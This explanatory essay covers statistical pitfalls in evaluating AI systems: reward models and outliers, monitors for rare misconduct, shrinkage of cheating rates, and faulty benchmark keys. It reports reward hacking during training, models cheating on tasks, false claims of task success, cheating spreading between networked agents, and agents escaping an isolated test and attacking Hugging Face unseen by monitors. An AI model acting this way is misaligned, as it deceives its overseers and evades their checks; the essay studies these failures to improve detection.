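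Strong responses are hard to tell apart. Even the best rubrics agreed with the judge on fewer than half of the stronger pairs. They may still have done no worse than guessing, because the researchers counted ties as errors and yes-or-no criteria easily produce ties. Accuracy on these pairs doesn't fully explain the improvement, since adding diverse responses lowered it slightly while raising every win rate.

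These stronger pairs were ordinary samples from a better model, and nobody had selected them for being unusual. Rubrics can miss unusual merits because, as Baldo and colleagues point out, they reward only what their writers thought to include. Comparing excellent responses adds the merits that distinguish them to the rubric, but a merit that none of those responses has would still get no credit.

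### Differences that do not exist

Reward models can also give very different scores to equally good responses. Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discretizing Reward Models*, used a question that asked for the name of a winner at Wimbledon in 2019, which has several equally correct answers. The reward model Skywork V1 gave −1.3 to Novak Djokovic, who won the men's singles, and −19.3 to Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles. Jack Sock, a wrong answer, got −18.8, slightly more than Farah.

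At β = 1, an 18-point reward gap multiplies the reference model's odds of answering Djokovic rather than Farah by about 66 million. Training would practically eliminate Farah, a correct answer, because it scored lower. Djokovic is much more famous, but fame doesn't explain all the scores. Barbora Strýcová and Hsieh Su-wei won the women's doubles together, yet Strýcová got −1.7 and Hsieh got −8.2.

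Viswanathan and colleagues propose two measures to replace the usual single accuracy figure. Discriminative ability is the chance that the better of two responses gets a clearly higher reward. Specificity is the chance that two equally good responses get nearly equal rewards. Both depend on the tolerance, which is the largest gap that counts as a tie. For the Wimbledon question, with a tolerance of 3 points, Skywork V1 had a discriminative ability of 83% and a specificity of 25%.

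They also prove that a reward model can rank every better response above every worse one and still have poor specificity. Suppose quality comes in equal steps, and the reward adds an error of up to half a step in either direction. The model then always ranks responses from different steps correctly, but almost never gives equally good responses exactly the same reward. Treating gaps of less than half a step as ties raises specificity to 75% and lowers discriminative ability between neighbouring steps to 87.5%. Rounding each reward to the correct step would bring both to 100%.

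In practice nobody knows where the steps are. Viswanathan and colleagues estimate them by running the reward model repeatedly with random parts switched off, which shows how uncertain each reward is. They then sort the responses into groups and give every response in a group the same reward. They trained some models on the raw rewards and others on the grouped rewards, and tested them on mathematics and on following instructions. The models trained on grouped rewards never did significantly worse than those trained on raw rewards, and often did much better.

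This seems to contradict *Chasing the Tail*, which recommends finer distinctions among the best responses. The two findings are compatible if the aim is for differences in reward to match differences in quality, but the remedies can still conflict. A reward model is likely to be uncertain about an exceptional response, and grouping could give that response the same reward as merely good ones. Viswanathan and colleagues' theory also assumes that quality rises in steps to a maximum and that errors never exceed half a step. Under those assumptions, no response can be far better than the usual best or be ranked below a worse one, as Farah was.

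### Raters who prefer familiar text

The people who supply the training data may themselves undervalue unusual responses. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, tested for typicality bias by modelling a response's reward as

reward = true quality + α × log(reference probability) + noise.

If α is above zero, raters prefer the more probable of two equally good responses.

The main test used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. The researchers compared 6,874 pairs of responses that answered the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. They measured how probable each response was using two large base models, which have learned to predict text but have not been trained on human preferences. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07. Moving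 from one standard deviation below average probability to one above raised the chance that raters found a response more helpful by 17 to 19 percentage points. When the researchers used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for differences in correctness, the estimates of α were 0.46 and 0.49.

In four other datasets, too, the preferred response was more often the more probable one, in 52% to 62% of pairs depending on the dataset and on which of five base models measured probability. The effect was weakest, at 52% to 56%, in the dataset in which people compared summaries. GPT-4 made the judgements in one of the other datasets, so not all of this evidence reflects human preferences. The tests also didn't adjust for quality, and the more probable response may often have been the better one.

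Matching on correctness is a stronger control, but equally correct responses can still differ in clarity or completeness. Clear sentences are often more probable, so part of the estimated α may reflect real differences in quality.

If the bias is real, it strengthens the pull of the reference model. Putting the biased reward into the training formula gives

new probability ∝ (reference probability)^γ × exp(true quality / β), with γ = 1 + α / β.

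Raising probabilities to a power above 1 makes large ones larger relative to small ones. Suppose three jokes are equally funny and the reference model produces them 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. Training without the bias would leave these shares unchanged, but with a power of γ = 2 they become 78%, 20% and 2%. *Verbalized Sampling* presents this as a cause of mode collapse, in which a trained model keeps giving the same few responses. One model gave the same joke about a car and a fork in the road five times out of five.

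The bias also limits what a developer can achieve by lowering β. With this bias, the original answer from the earlier example needs a lead in true quality of 6.9 × (α + β). As β approaches zero, the pull of the reference model vanishes, but the answer still needs a lead of 6.9α because the reward itself is biased towards the competing answer.

The HelpSteer estimates don't show how large γ is, because the researchers measured the average log-probability per token (a word or part of a word), while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response. For two responses of 200 tokens each, an α of 0.57 per token corresponds to about 0.003 on the whole response. At β = 0.1 that makes γ about 1.03, whereas putting 0.57 into the formula would give 6.7. Even a γ of 1.03 can matter, because log-probabilities of whole responses can differ by 100 or more, and a difference of 100 would favor the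 more typical response by an extra factor of about 17. The data are therefore good evidence that raters lean toward typical text, but weak evidence about how much this narrows the range of a trained model's responses.

Training doesn't seem to erase the less typical responses. The same researchers asked models for several responses, with a probability for each, instead of a single response. This made the models' creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse without retraining.

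### Why developers distrust extreme rewards

Weakening the pull of the reference model would help original responses, but also responses that earn high rewards by exploiting the reward model's errors, which is known as reward hacking. Baldo and colleagues observed reward hacking when they trained a model for 200 steps on each of two tasks, counselling patients and writing short stories. The reward rose throughout, while scores on separate tests rose and then fell. The counselling score peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37, and the writing score fell from 58.9 to 54.8.

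By the end, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. About 60% of counselling replies began with "Okay", up from almost none at the start. These responses were unusual by the reference model's standards and had very high rewards, so they would have looked like genuine outliers from the numbers alone.

The same thing happens without any training when a developer generates many responses and keeps the one with the highest reward, a method called best-of-N. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) tested this with up to 512 responses per question from a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B. On BigBench-Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning problems, accuracy peaked at 17.3% and then fell to 1.7% at 512 responses.

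Normal noise in the reward model's scores can't easily explain such a fall, because choosing from more candidates would still improve the result on average. The fall suggests that the reward model's errors have heavier tails than quality does, so searching more candidates finds more errors. This is the best argument for keeping a model close to its reference, and it applies most strongly to the responses that a defender of outliers would want to protect.

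### Penalties for being far from normal

The reference-model penalty treats all improbable wording alike. Newer methods instead penalize responses whose internal representations, the lists of numbers a model computes while reading the text, are far from normal.

Yu and colleagues train a second, smaller network to predict the reward model's internal representation. They train it only on typical responses, so it predicts badly when a response is unlike them. The adjusted score is

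reward − λ × (prediction error)²,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The table compares three ways to choose among the responses. Each cell gives the highest accuracy for any number of responses, followed by the accuracy at 512.

| Test | Reward only | Typicality only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3%, 71.5% | 81.3%, 80.3% | 82.6%, 81.1% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5%, 8.5% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 12.3%, 10.1% |
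| BigBench-Hard | 17.3%, 1.7% | 22.9%, 22.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |

The penalty prevented most of the decline on GSM8K and some of it elsewhere. On the two harder tests, ignoring the reward and choosing the most typical response worked best. The network was trained only on GSM8K questions, so its estimates of what is typical generalized surprisingly well.

The penalty for atypical responses can be severe. Yu and colleagues put typicality and reward on a common scale and tested different weights for them on GSM8K. The best weights were 0.8 for typicality and 0.2 for reward. With these weights, a response that is one standard deviation less typical than another needs a reward four standard deviations higher to beat it. In one example, a wordy, wrong solution had the highest reward of 1,000 responses but fell to 996th after the adjustment. An excellent solution in an unfamiliar format could fall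 just as far.

Yu and colleagues criticize an earlier method for keeping the whole distribution of selected responses close to normal, because this can block unusual responses that are really better. Their own tests can't show whether they avoided this problem. The tests score each answer only as right or wrong, so an elegant solution earns no more than a routine one, and an answer better than the official one would count as an error. A method can also reject every unusual correct solution and still raise accuracy, as long as it rejects more wrong ones. On BigBench-Hard, the most typical response was still wrong 78% of the time.

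Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, try to make the distance more meaningful. They train the reward model to compress each response into a short internal summary that keeps what predicts human preferences and discards the rest. They then penalize each response in proportion to how far its summary lies from those of the starting model's responses. They use the Mahalanobis distance, which is measured in standard deviations and accounts for correlations between the numbers in the summary.

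In principle, this penalty discourages original answers less than the reference-model penalty does, because an answer in surprising words could still have an ordinary summary and so be penalized only slightly. Miao and colleagues trained models with each penalty and had GPT-4 compare their responses. For Llama-2-7B, the model trained with the new penalty won 57% of comparisons on requests for help and lost 13%, with the rest tied. On prompts that test for harmful answers, it won 30% and lost 24%.

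The evidence that distance indicates exploitation also comes from GPT-4's checks for known faults such as excessive caution, irrelevance and repetition. Across four language models and fifteen datasets, the responses GPT-4 flagged were far from normal in the compressed summaries, while the trained models' other responses stayed close. In an ordinary reward model, outliers were not a reliable sign of exploitation, so a developer who applied the same distance penalty there could punish many harmless responses.

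GPT-4 sorted the responses into exploited and normal ones, with no category for unusually good ones. The distance penalty could discourage such responses because it ignores direction. A response three standard deviations better than normal on some feature is penalized as much as one three standard deviations worse. Compressing the summary to what people care about doesn't solve this, because they care about exceptional quality too. Miao and colleagues also count suspicious responses using a statistical cut-off, set so that about 1% of the starting model's own responses would exceed it if its assumptions hold, and that 1% could include the model's best work.

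Baldo and colleagues penalize specific behaviours instead of using distance. Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 recent responses with their rewards and looks for bad habits that the reward model seems to encourage. It can add one penalty at a time, and only if it finds the habit in responses to at least two different prompts. A smaller model then checks every new response and subtracts half a point for each penalized habit it finds.

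With this method, the average counselling score late in training was 3.84, compared with 3.39 for training on the reward alone. The writing score was 60.8, compared with 56.0. Retraining the reward model on the discovered habits did not prevent new exploitation, and the penalties still helped.

A strange and excellent response would probably escape these penalties, because they target habits that recur across prompts. That makes the method more promising for outliers than a distance penalty, although Baldo and colleagues report average scores and did not test such responses separately. The method can only subtract points, so it cannot correct the score of an original response that the reward model has already rated too low.

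## Can automated monitors recognize rare, serious misconduct?

Even an accurate monitor can be of little use against misconduct that almost never happens. Suppose misconduct occurs in 1 of every 10,000 transcripts (records of what an AI system wrote and did during one task). The monitor flags 90% of the transcripts that contain misconduct and 1% of those that don't. In a million transcripts, it flags 90 of the 100 with misconduct and 9,999 of the 999,900 without. Only 90 of its 10,089 flags, or 0.9%, are correct.

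People who hear "90% detection, 1% false alarms" tend to expect most flags to be right, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson (1999) argued in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that the false alarm rate is the main limit on software that detects break-ins to computer systems. The same is true of the monitor in the example. Catching all 100 offences would raise the share of correct flags only to 1.0%, while cutting false alarms from 1% to 0.1% would raise it to 8.3%. For half its flags to be right, the monitor could flag only one innocent transcript in about 11,000.

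*AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a test of language models as monitors, measures the share of misconduct they miss and the share of harmless work they flag. Neither figure depends on how common misconduct is, so an operator also needs the base rate to work out how likely a flag is to be right. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) assumes a base rate of 8%, using the share of user requests that are malicious as the closest available proxy. It calls a monitor informative if it misses at most 25% of the bad cases and at least 70% of its flags are right, and none of the models it tested balanced the two well enough. A monitor that just met both standards would flag about 2.8% of harmless cases. If misconduct occurred in 1 of 10,000 transcripts, about 1 in 370 of that monitor's flags would be right.

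More evidence can make a weak flag useful. In the first example, a flag multiplies the odds of misconduct by 90, which raises its probability from 0.01% to 0.9%. A second, independent flag on the same AI agent would raise it to 45%, and a third to 99%. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting policies because acting on every alarm is expensive and ignoring alarms makes the detector useless. Waiting works if offenders repeat themselves and the flags rest on different evidence. It doesn't help with a single disastrous act, and a monitor that rereads the same transcript will probably repeat any mistake it made.

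### What a miss costs

An operator who wants as few mistakes as possible should flag a transcript only when misconduct is more likely than not. The evidence then has to overcome the base rate. Statisticians measure evidence by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often a guilty transcript would produce it than an innocent one. The best rule is to flag a transcript if

likelihood ratio > (innocent transcripts per guilty one) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss).

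When one transcript in 10,000 contains misconduct and a miss is as bad as a false alarm, the evidence must favour misconduct by about 10,000 to 1 to justify a flag. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, 10 to 1 is enough.

Suppose that suspicion scores are normally distributed with the same spread for guilty and innocent transcripts, and that the two averages are far enough apart for a monitor to catch 90% of guilty transcripts while flagging 1% of innocent ones. The table shows the expected results for a million transcripts, with harm expressed as an equivalent number of false alarms.

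| Evidence needed for a flag | Offences caught (of 100) | False alarms | Flags that are right | Total mistakes | Total cost if a miss costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 10,000 to 1 | 23 | 7 | 77% | 84 | 77,300 |
| 10 to 1 | 88 | 7,300 | 1.2% | 7,312 | 19,500 |
| No flags at all | 0 | 0 | – | 100 | 100,000 |

The accurate monitor misses 77 of 100 offences and makes only 16 fewer mistakes than a monitor that never flags anything. The base rate, evidence and suspicion scores are the same in every row. The accurate monitor misses so many offences because the operator counts a missed offence as no worse than a wasted review.

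A low base rate lowers every transcript's log odds of misconduct by the same amount, here 9.2, whereas shrinkage moves the most extreme test scores furthest. The low base rate therefore can't change the order of the transcripts, and strong enough evidence always overcomes it.

The harm from a missed case doesn't justify every threshold an operator might choose, though. If a miss were 100,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the rule would flag transcripts even when the evidence favoured innocence by almost 10 to 1, and the monitor would flag 12% of all harmless work. Reviewing a flag takes a few minutes, but stopping a system can disrupt thousands of users, so it makes sense to set a low threshold for review and a much higher one for shutdown.

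Companies seem to get far fewer alerts than the second row implies. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents had covered tens of millions of runs in five months. It raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, many of them from deliberate tests, and none of the highest severity. A 1% false alarm rate would have produced hundreds of thousands of alerts. The monitor also flagged every case that employees had reported separately, which is some evidence that it misses little of the misconduct an employee would notice.

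Some language-model judges do poorly even when the target is fairly common. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested ways to detect when an AI agent wrongly reported that it had completed a task. When each detector could flag 10% of runs, a simple statistical classifier caught 72% of these false successes, and the best language-model judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, caught 13%. Random flagging would have caught 10%. Sonnet 4.5 is now an old model, so the gap may have narrowed. Half of the classifier's flags were false alarms, even though the paper's figures imply that about 7% of the runs were false successes, 700 times the base rate in the example.

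### Do monitors allow for rarity?

Developers often train a detector on equal numbers of good and bad examples, because real offences are scarce. If such a detector reports a 99% probability of misconduct, that figure is right only for a population that is half guilty. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the right probability is about 1%. An operator who knows the real base rate can correct the odds with one multiplication. If nobody knows it, a program can estimate it from unlabelled cases by alternating between guessing the base rate and recalculating each case's probability. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) tested this method on a text classifier called Jev and found that it made the probabilities more trustworthy on two datasets. Those tests involved moderate changes in how common each category was, so they provide little evidence about offences as rare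 as 1 in 10,000.

A language model used as a monitor could in principle adjust its verdicts if the prompt stated the base rate of misconduct. As of early December 2026, no published experiment appears to have tested this with misconduct monitors. The nearest evidence comes from a different task. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked six open-weight language models whether German texts were written by a person or an AI, and told them that either 20% or 80% of the texts were AI-written. He tested each model before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

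Going from 20% to 80% multiplies the prior odds by 16, so an ideal judge's log odds should rise by 2.77 for every text. Before post-training, the models' log odds rose by 0.18 to 1.40, or 6% to 51% of the ideal. After post-training, five of the six models overreacted, with increases of 3.67 to 10.93. The prompt's wording also had a large effect. Gemma 3 4B shifted by 10.65 when the prompt gave the share of AI texts first and by 5.61 when it gave the share of human texts first.

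Stating the base rate mostly moved the models' thresholds. It had a small and inconsistent effect on their ability to tell the two kinds of text apart, which was often poor. In a third of the comparisons, the threshold didn't move because the model gave nearly every text the same answer at both base rates.

Errors of this size would matter for rare misconduct. A monitor that gave the base rate twice its proper weight would treat 1 in 10,000 as if it were 1 in 100 million, and one that gave it half its proper weight would treat it as 1 in 100. These figures extrapolate a long way from base rates of 20% and 80%, and from small models to the much larger ones companies use. Still, the possibility of such errors is a reason to have the monitor report only the strength of the evidence, and to account for the base rate and the harm from each kind of error afterwards with ordinary arithmetic.

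### People who search for rare things

For two decades, psychologists have studied how rarity affects human searchers. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes a simulated baggage check by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people required much more evidence before reporting one, a shift of 1.8 standard deviations. Their ability to tell targets from other items did not change reliably. Small studies tended to report larger shifts, which suggests that publication bias has inflated the average, but the direction of the shift is hardly in doubt.

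People therefore behave roughly like an accuracy-maximizing monitor, though they may adjust less to the rarity of targets. Consider a searcher who, when targets are common, misses 7% of them and wrongly reports one in 7% of searches without a target. If that searcher then adjusted perfectly to maximize accuracy, they would miss 53% of targets at a base rate of 1%. A miss rate of 30% therefore looks more like a sensible response to the wrong goal than like carelessness. Carelessness probably contributes too, since Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute most of the misses in their own experiment to lapses of attention.

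Offering larger rewards for finding rare targets helps somewhat. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when those targets earned a larger reward, although rarity still influenced them more than the reward did. Most other remedies have worked poorly. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including slower responses and searching in pairs. Only inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and it also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting extra test cases was no better than having two people check each image.

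A language model that reads each transcript in a fresh session isn't affected by boredom or by how many harmless transcripts came before. The human results apply more directly to the people who check its flags. In the opening example, 0.9% of the flagged transcripts contain misconduct, which is close to the 1% prevalence at which Wolfe's searchers missed 30% of the targets. If the reviewers also missed 30%, they would recognize 63 of the 90 offences that the monitor had caught. Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after every decision makes the shift larger, but reviewers of serious cases seldom get such feedback. Without it, people in some classification tasks have done the opposite and started counting milder cases as offences when clear ones became rare.

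Models may be vulnerable to something similar when they judge several items in one session. *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (2026) had models act as guards that release some items and hold back restricted ones. In every model tested, correctly releasing one item made the model more likely to release a restricted item that resembled it. The resemblance caused this more than the rarity of restricted items did, and most of the effect disappeared when the prompt gave each item's status next to it. But when misconduct is rare, nearly everything a monitor has just approved will be harmless, and some of it will resemble the offence.

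### A prior that hides the worst model

Shrinkage in the strict sense enters when an evaluator estimates how often a whole AI model misbehaves. Suppose earlier models cheated in about 2% of their runs, and the evaluator gives this experience the weight of 100 runs, two of them with cheating. A new model then cheats in 10 of 20 runs. The estimate is

(2 + 10) / (100 + 20) = 10%.

The observed rate is 50%, and B is 100/120, or 0.83. Under a prior of this kind, a model has about a 1 in 2,800 chance of having a true rate above 10%, so most of the new model's cheating counts as bad luck.

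Recent results show how wrong this prior would be. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often 20 AI models cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the rates ranged from 0.8% of runs for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. At least nine of the 20 models cheated in more than 10% of runs.

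The table shows how shrinkage would change some of these scores if each came from 125 independent runs, five per scenario. The wide prior has an average of 15% and a standard deviation of 16 points, so it has the weight of only four runs.

| Model | Measured rate | Estimate with the narrow prior | Estimate with the wide prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | 3.2% | 4.4% |
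| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | 11.2% | 18.5% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 29.2% | 49.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 35.8% | 61.3% |

The narrow prior lowers the worst model's estimated cheating rate by almost half even after 125 runs, while the wide prior barely changes any score. With the wide prior, the model that cheated in 10 of 20 runs gets an estimate of 44%. Pooling is therefore safe if the evaluator uses the models' results to estimate how much they differ. Some pooling is worthwhile because the scores are noisy. For example, Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5.

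Grouping the models by developer would not solve the problem. OpenAI and Anthropic models have the seven lowest cheating rates, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs, more than three times as often as Opus 5.5. Google's Gemini 4 models cheated in between 8.0% and 19.5% of runs, so a prior based on them would have predicted Gemini 3.8 Flash's rate poorly.

Old audits can mislead an evaluator in the same way. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, studied a cybersecurity test on which one earlier audit had found cheating in 0.3% of the logs and another in 3.4% of the successful runs. He audited each of 1,518 runs by 22 models. With the ordinary prompt, 37.1% of the successful runs involved cheating, and all but one of the models cheated. The audits covered different models and runs, so part of the increase may be real, but an evaluator who relied on the earlier figures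 would have dismissed much of the evidence of cheating.

Automated audits are also likely to undercount misconduct. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, used a language model to look for cheating in its own tests and checked the model against cases that people had identified by hand. Because the monitor may still have missed some cases, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* presents its cheating rates as lower bounds. When misconduct is very rare, the number of flags is almost useless for estimating its rate. The monitor in the opening example flags 10,089 transcripts in a million, and would flag 10,000 even if there were no misconduct.

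Misconduct can also cluster within one group of AI agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, some of them in networks of 256. In the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. If a tenth of the agents had such a neighbour, the pooled rate would be 6.2%, which is too low for those agents and too high for the rest. A monitor that knew an agent's neighbour had cheated should start from odds of cheating almost 40 times as high as for an agent without a cheating neighbour.

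### One severe event among thousands

An average score can obscure rare, serious misconduct even if the monitor scores every transcript correctly. Suppose a monitor rates severity from 0 to 100, and harmless transcripts average 5 with a standard deviation of 3. One transcript in 10,000 records an act of sabotage and scores 95. That transcript is 30 standard deviations above the harmless average, but it raises the overall average by only 0.009, less than a third of the standard error for 10,000 scores. A model that was slightly careless all the time, averaging 5.5, would look much worse by this measure.

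The highest score is a better guide to such events, provided the evaluator accounts for the number of transcripts. With normally distributed noise, the highest of 10,000 harmless scores would be about 17, and it would rise slowly as the evaluator read more transcripts. Noise of this kind clearly would not explain a score of 95.

Averages over scenarios have the same weakness. A model that cheats in every run of one scenario and never in the other 24 averages 4%, the same as a model that cheats in 4% of runs in every scenario. The first model's cheating is predictable and may be easy to fix, but it may be dangerous if that scenario resembles an important job. Gray Swan's headline figure doesn't distinguish between the two models, although the company also publishes results for each environment.

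A monitor's coverage rate is also an average. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that OpenAI left less than 0.1% of its internal traffic unmonitored. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's monitors, which read the models' written reasoning, did not catch the attack because they did not run on those tests. Serious misconduct is probably not spread evenly over an AI company's traffic. An agent with hacking tools and a reason to use them is more likely to do harm than one editing a spreadsheet, so a 0.1% gap can contain most of the risk if it includes such agents.

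### Forecasting misconduct before it happens

A developer may have to judge the risk of misconduct that has never appeared in testing. Counting failures doesn't help, because a thousand transcripts would probably all be clean whether the true rate was 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 10 million. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) instead measures each query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model's response to it will show the bad behaviour. This chance can be far too small for the behaviour to appear in a single answer. The method then extrapolates from the highest probabilities, using the theory of how the largest values in big samples behave.

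As a simplified example, suppose a developer measures the elicitation probability of 1,000 queries and finds that each time the threshold is raised tenfold, a tenth as many queries exceed it.

| Elicitation probability of at least | Share of queries | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10 | Measured |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 | Measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | Measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Forecast |
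| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 | Forecast |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Forecast |

Asking each of the 1,000 queries once would almost certainly produce no misconduct. But if the pattern continues and the public sends 10 million queries, about ten of them will each have at least a 10% chance of producing it.

The paper reports that its forecasts worked in every setting tested, including for behaviours that never appeared in the evaluation. Forecasts like these depend heavily on the assumed shape of the tail. A method based on the log-normal distribution, whose tail was too thin, moderately underestimated the most extreme probabilities and vastly underestimated how often dangerous queries occur. In the example, if each further step left a twentieth of the queries instead of a tenth, the forecast would drop from ten dangerous queries to about one.

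The forecasts also depend on accurate elicitation probabilities, which are hard to measure when they are tiny. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes estimating them with rare-event sampling, a family of methods that break an unlikely outcome into a series of likelier steps. For example, four steps with a probability of 1 in 10 each make up an event with a probability of 1 in 10,000. Text is hard to change in small increments, so the method uses steps in the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text.

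Forecasting rare misconduct from an evaluation assumes that the test queries resemble those the model will meet in use, and that one offence doesn't cause another. The second assumption fails when agents can see each other's work. In Vaid's experiments, 94% of agents that saw a teammate's cheating accepted then cheated too, though agents working alone rarely did. In the Hugging Face incident, according to Faisal, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages. A forecast based on testing agents one at a time would have treated each as a small, independent risk.

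## Can evaluators recognize work better than their reference answers?

A correct answer can get a low mark because the reference answer is wrong. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished calculations from current research in theoretical physics. Specialists supplied the problems and their own solutions, and a typical problem would take a world expert up to a day. The best agent, running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, seemed at first to fail several. The researchers looked more closely, consulted the specialists and found subtle errors in the human solutions. In all of these cases Astra's answer agreed with the corrected solution, and its final score was 49 out of 50.

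The researchers asked for numerical answers that nobody could guess, so any disagreement was easy to spot. A disagreement doesn't show which number is wrong, but the specialists could recheck their own calculations. A grader that only compared answers with the key would have counted each disagreement as Astra's mistake. If four of the solutions had been wrong, it would have scored Astra 45 out of 50.

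As a model improves, its disagreements with the reference answers become weaker evidence that it is wrong. Suppose that 5% of the answers in the key are wrong, and that the key and the model make their mistakes independently. If the model gets 60% of the questions right, the key alone is wrong in about 7% of their disagreements. If the model gets 98% right, that share rises to 71%, so a key that is reasonable for grading the weaker model is a poor one for grading the stronger model.

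Even Astra's one remaining failure is hard to interpret. The problem was to find a differential equation that produces a given curve. No agent solved it, and the official solution depends on interpreting some of the question's terms loosely.

### Faulty keys in six physics tests

Errors of this kind are common in benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing AI models. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists examine 308 apparent errors by GPT-5.6-Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, on six benchmarks. The physicists attributed 194 to faulty questions or reference answers, 95 to grading mistakes and 19 to the model. One automated grader gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the reference answer was written as √6P/18, which is the same quantity.

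On four of the benchmarks, the physicists looked only at questions that the model had failed on every attempt, which are the most likely to be flawed. So the result doesn't mean that 94% of a model's answers marked wrong are actually right.

The table compares GPT-5.6-Sol with a much weaker model, Qwen3.8-27B, before and after the corrections. HLE-Physics is the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of hard academic questions. CMT-Benchmark covers the theory of solids and liquids, and CritPt contains research-level problems.

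| Benchmark | GPT-5.6-Sol | Qwen3.8-27B | Gap between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 47% → 79% | 24% → 39% | 23 → 40 points |
| CMT-Benchmark | 61% → 87% | 28% → 55% | 34 → 33 points |
| CritPt | 32% → 88% | 5% → 28% | 27 → 59 points |

On two of the three benchmarks, the faulty materials had made the stronger model's lead look much smaller than it was. A wrong answer key doesn't lower the score of a model that would have failed the question anyway, so it tends to compress scores at the top. The comparison is rough because the experts dropped many of the flawed questions and the two CritPt scores come from different evaluators. On CMT-Benchmark, where the experts repaired 29 questions and dropped only one, the gap hardly changed.

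### Predicting a new model's score from older ones

A strong model can also get a misleading score if evaluators estimate that score from weaker models' results. Running a full benchmark is expensive, so researchers often ask a new model a few questions and predict the rest. *tinyBenchmarks* (Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues, 2024) reported that 100 well-chosen questions were enough to estimate a model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with 14,000 questions. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) predicts scores from whatever answers are available from earlier models.

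A simple version has four steps.

1. Collect earlier models' answers to every question in the benchmark.
2. Pick about 50 questions at random.
3. Fit a regression that predicts each earlier model's full score from its answers to those 50.
4. Ask the new model the same 50 questions and put its results into the regression.

This works for a new model that resembles the earlier ones, because similar models tend to get the same questions right and wrong. Success on one question is then evidence about many others.

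In *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025) tested 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, each with results from at least 84 models. In one test, they chose the earlier and new models at random from the same pool. In the other, they used the weakest half of the models as the earlier ones and the strongest 30% as the new ones, which is closer to what happens when a company releases a better model. The table gives the average error in percentage points for five of the methods.

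| Method | Similar models, 50 questions | Stronger models, 50 questions | Stronger models, 200 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average of random questions | 4.8 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Regression on random questions | 2.9 | 13.6 | 11.1 |
| Regression on the best of 10,000 random sets | 2.7 | 12.8 | 11.1 |
| GP-IRT, from *tinyBenchmarks* | 3.3 | 4.7 | 2.5 |
| AIPW, a self-correcting method | 3.3 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

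The method that was most accurate for models similar to earlier ones had almost three times the error of a plain average for stronger models. The plain average doesn't use earlier models, so it did equally well in both tests.

The shrinkage formula suggests one reason. Suppose the earlier models average 50%, with a standard deviation of 10 points. A score based on 50 questions has a noise standard deviation of about 7 points, so B is about 0.33. If a new model's true score is 90%, shrinking its measured score toward the earlier models' average gives an estimate of 77% on average, which is 13 points too low.

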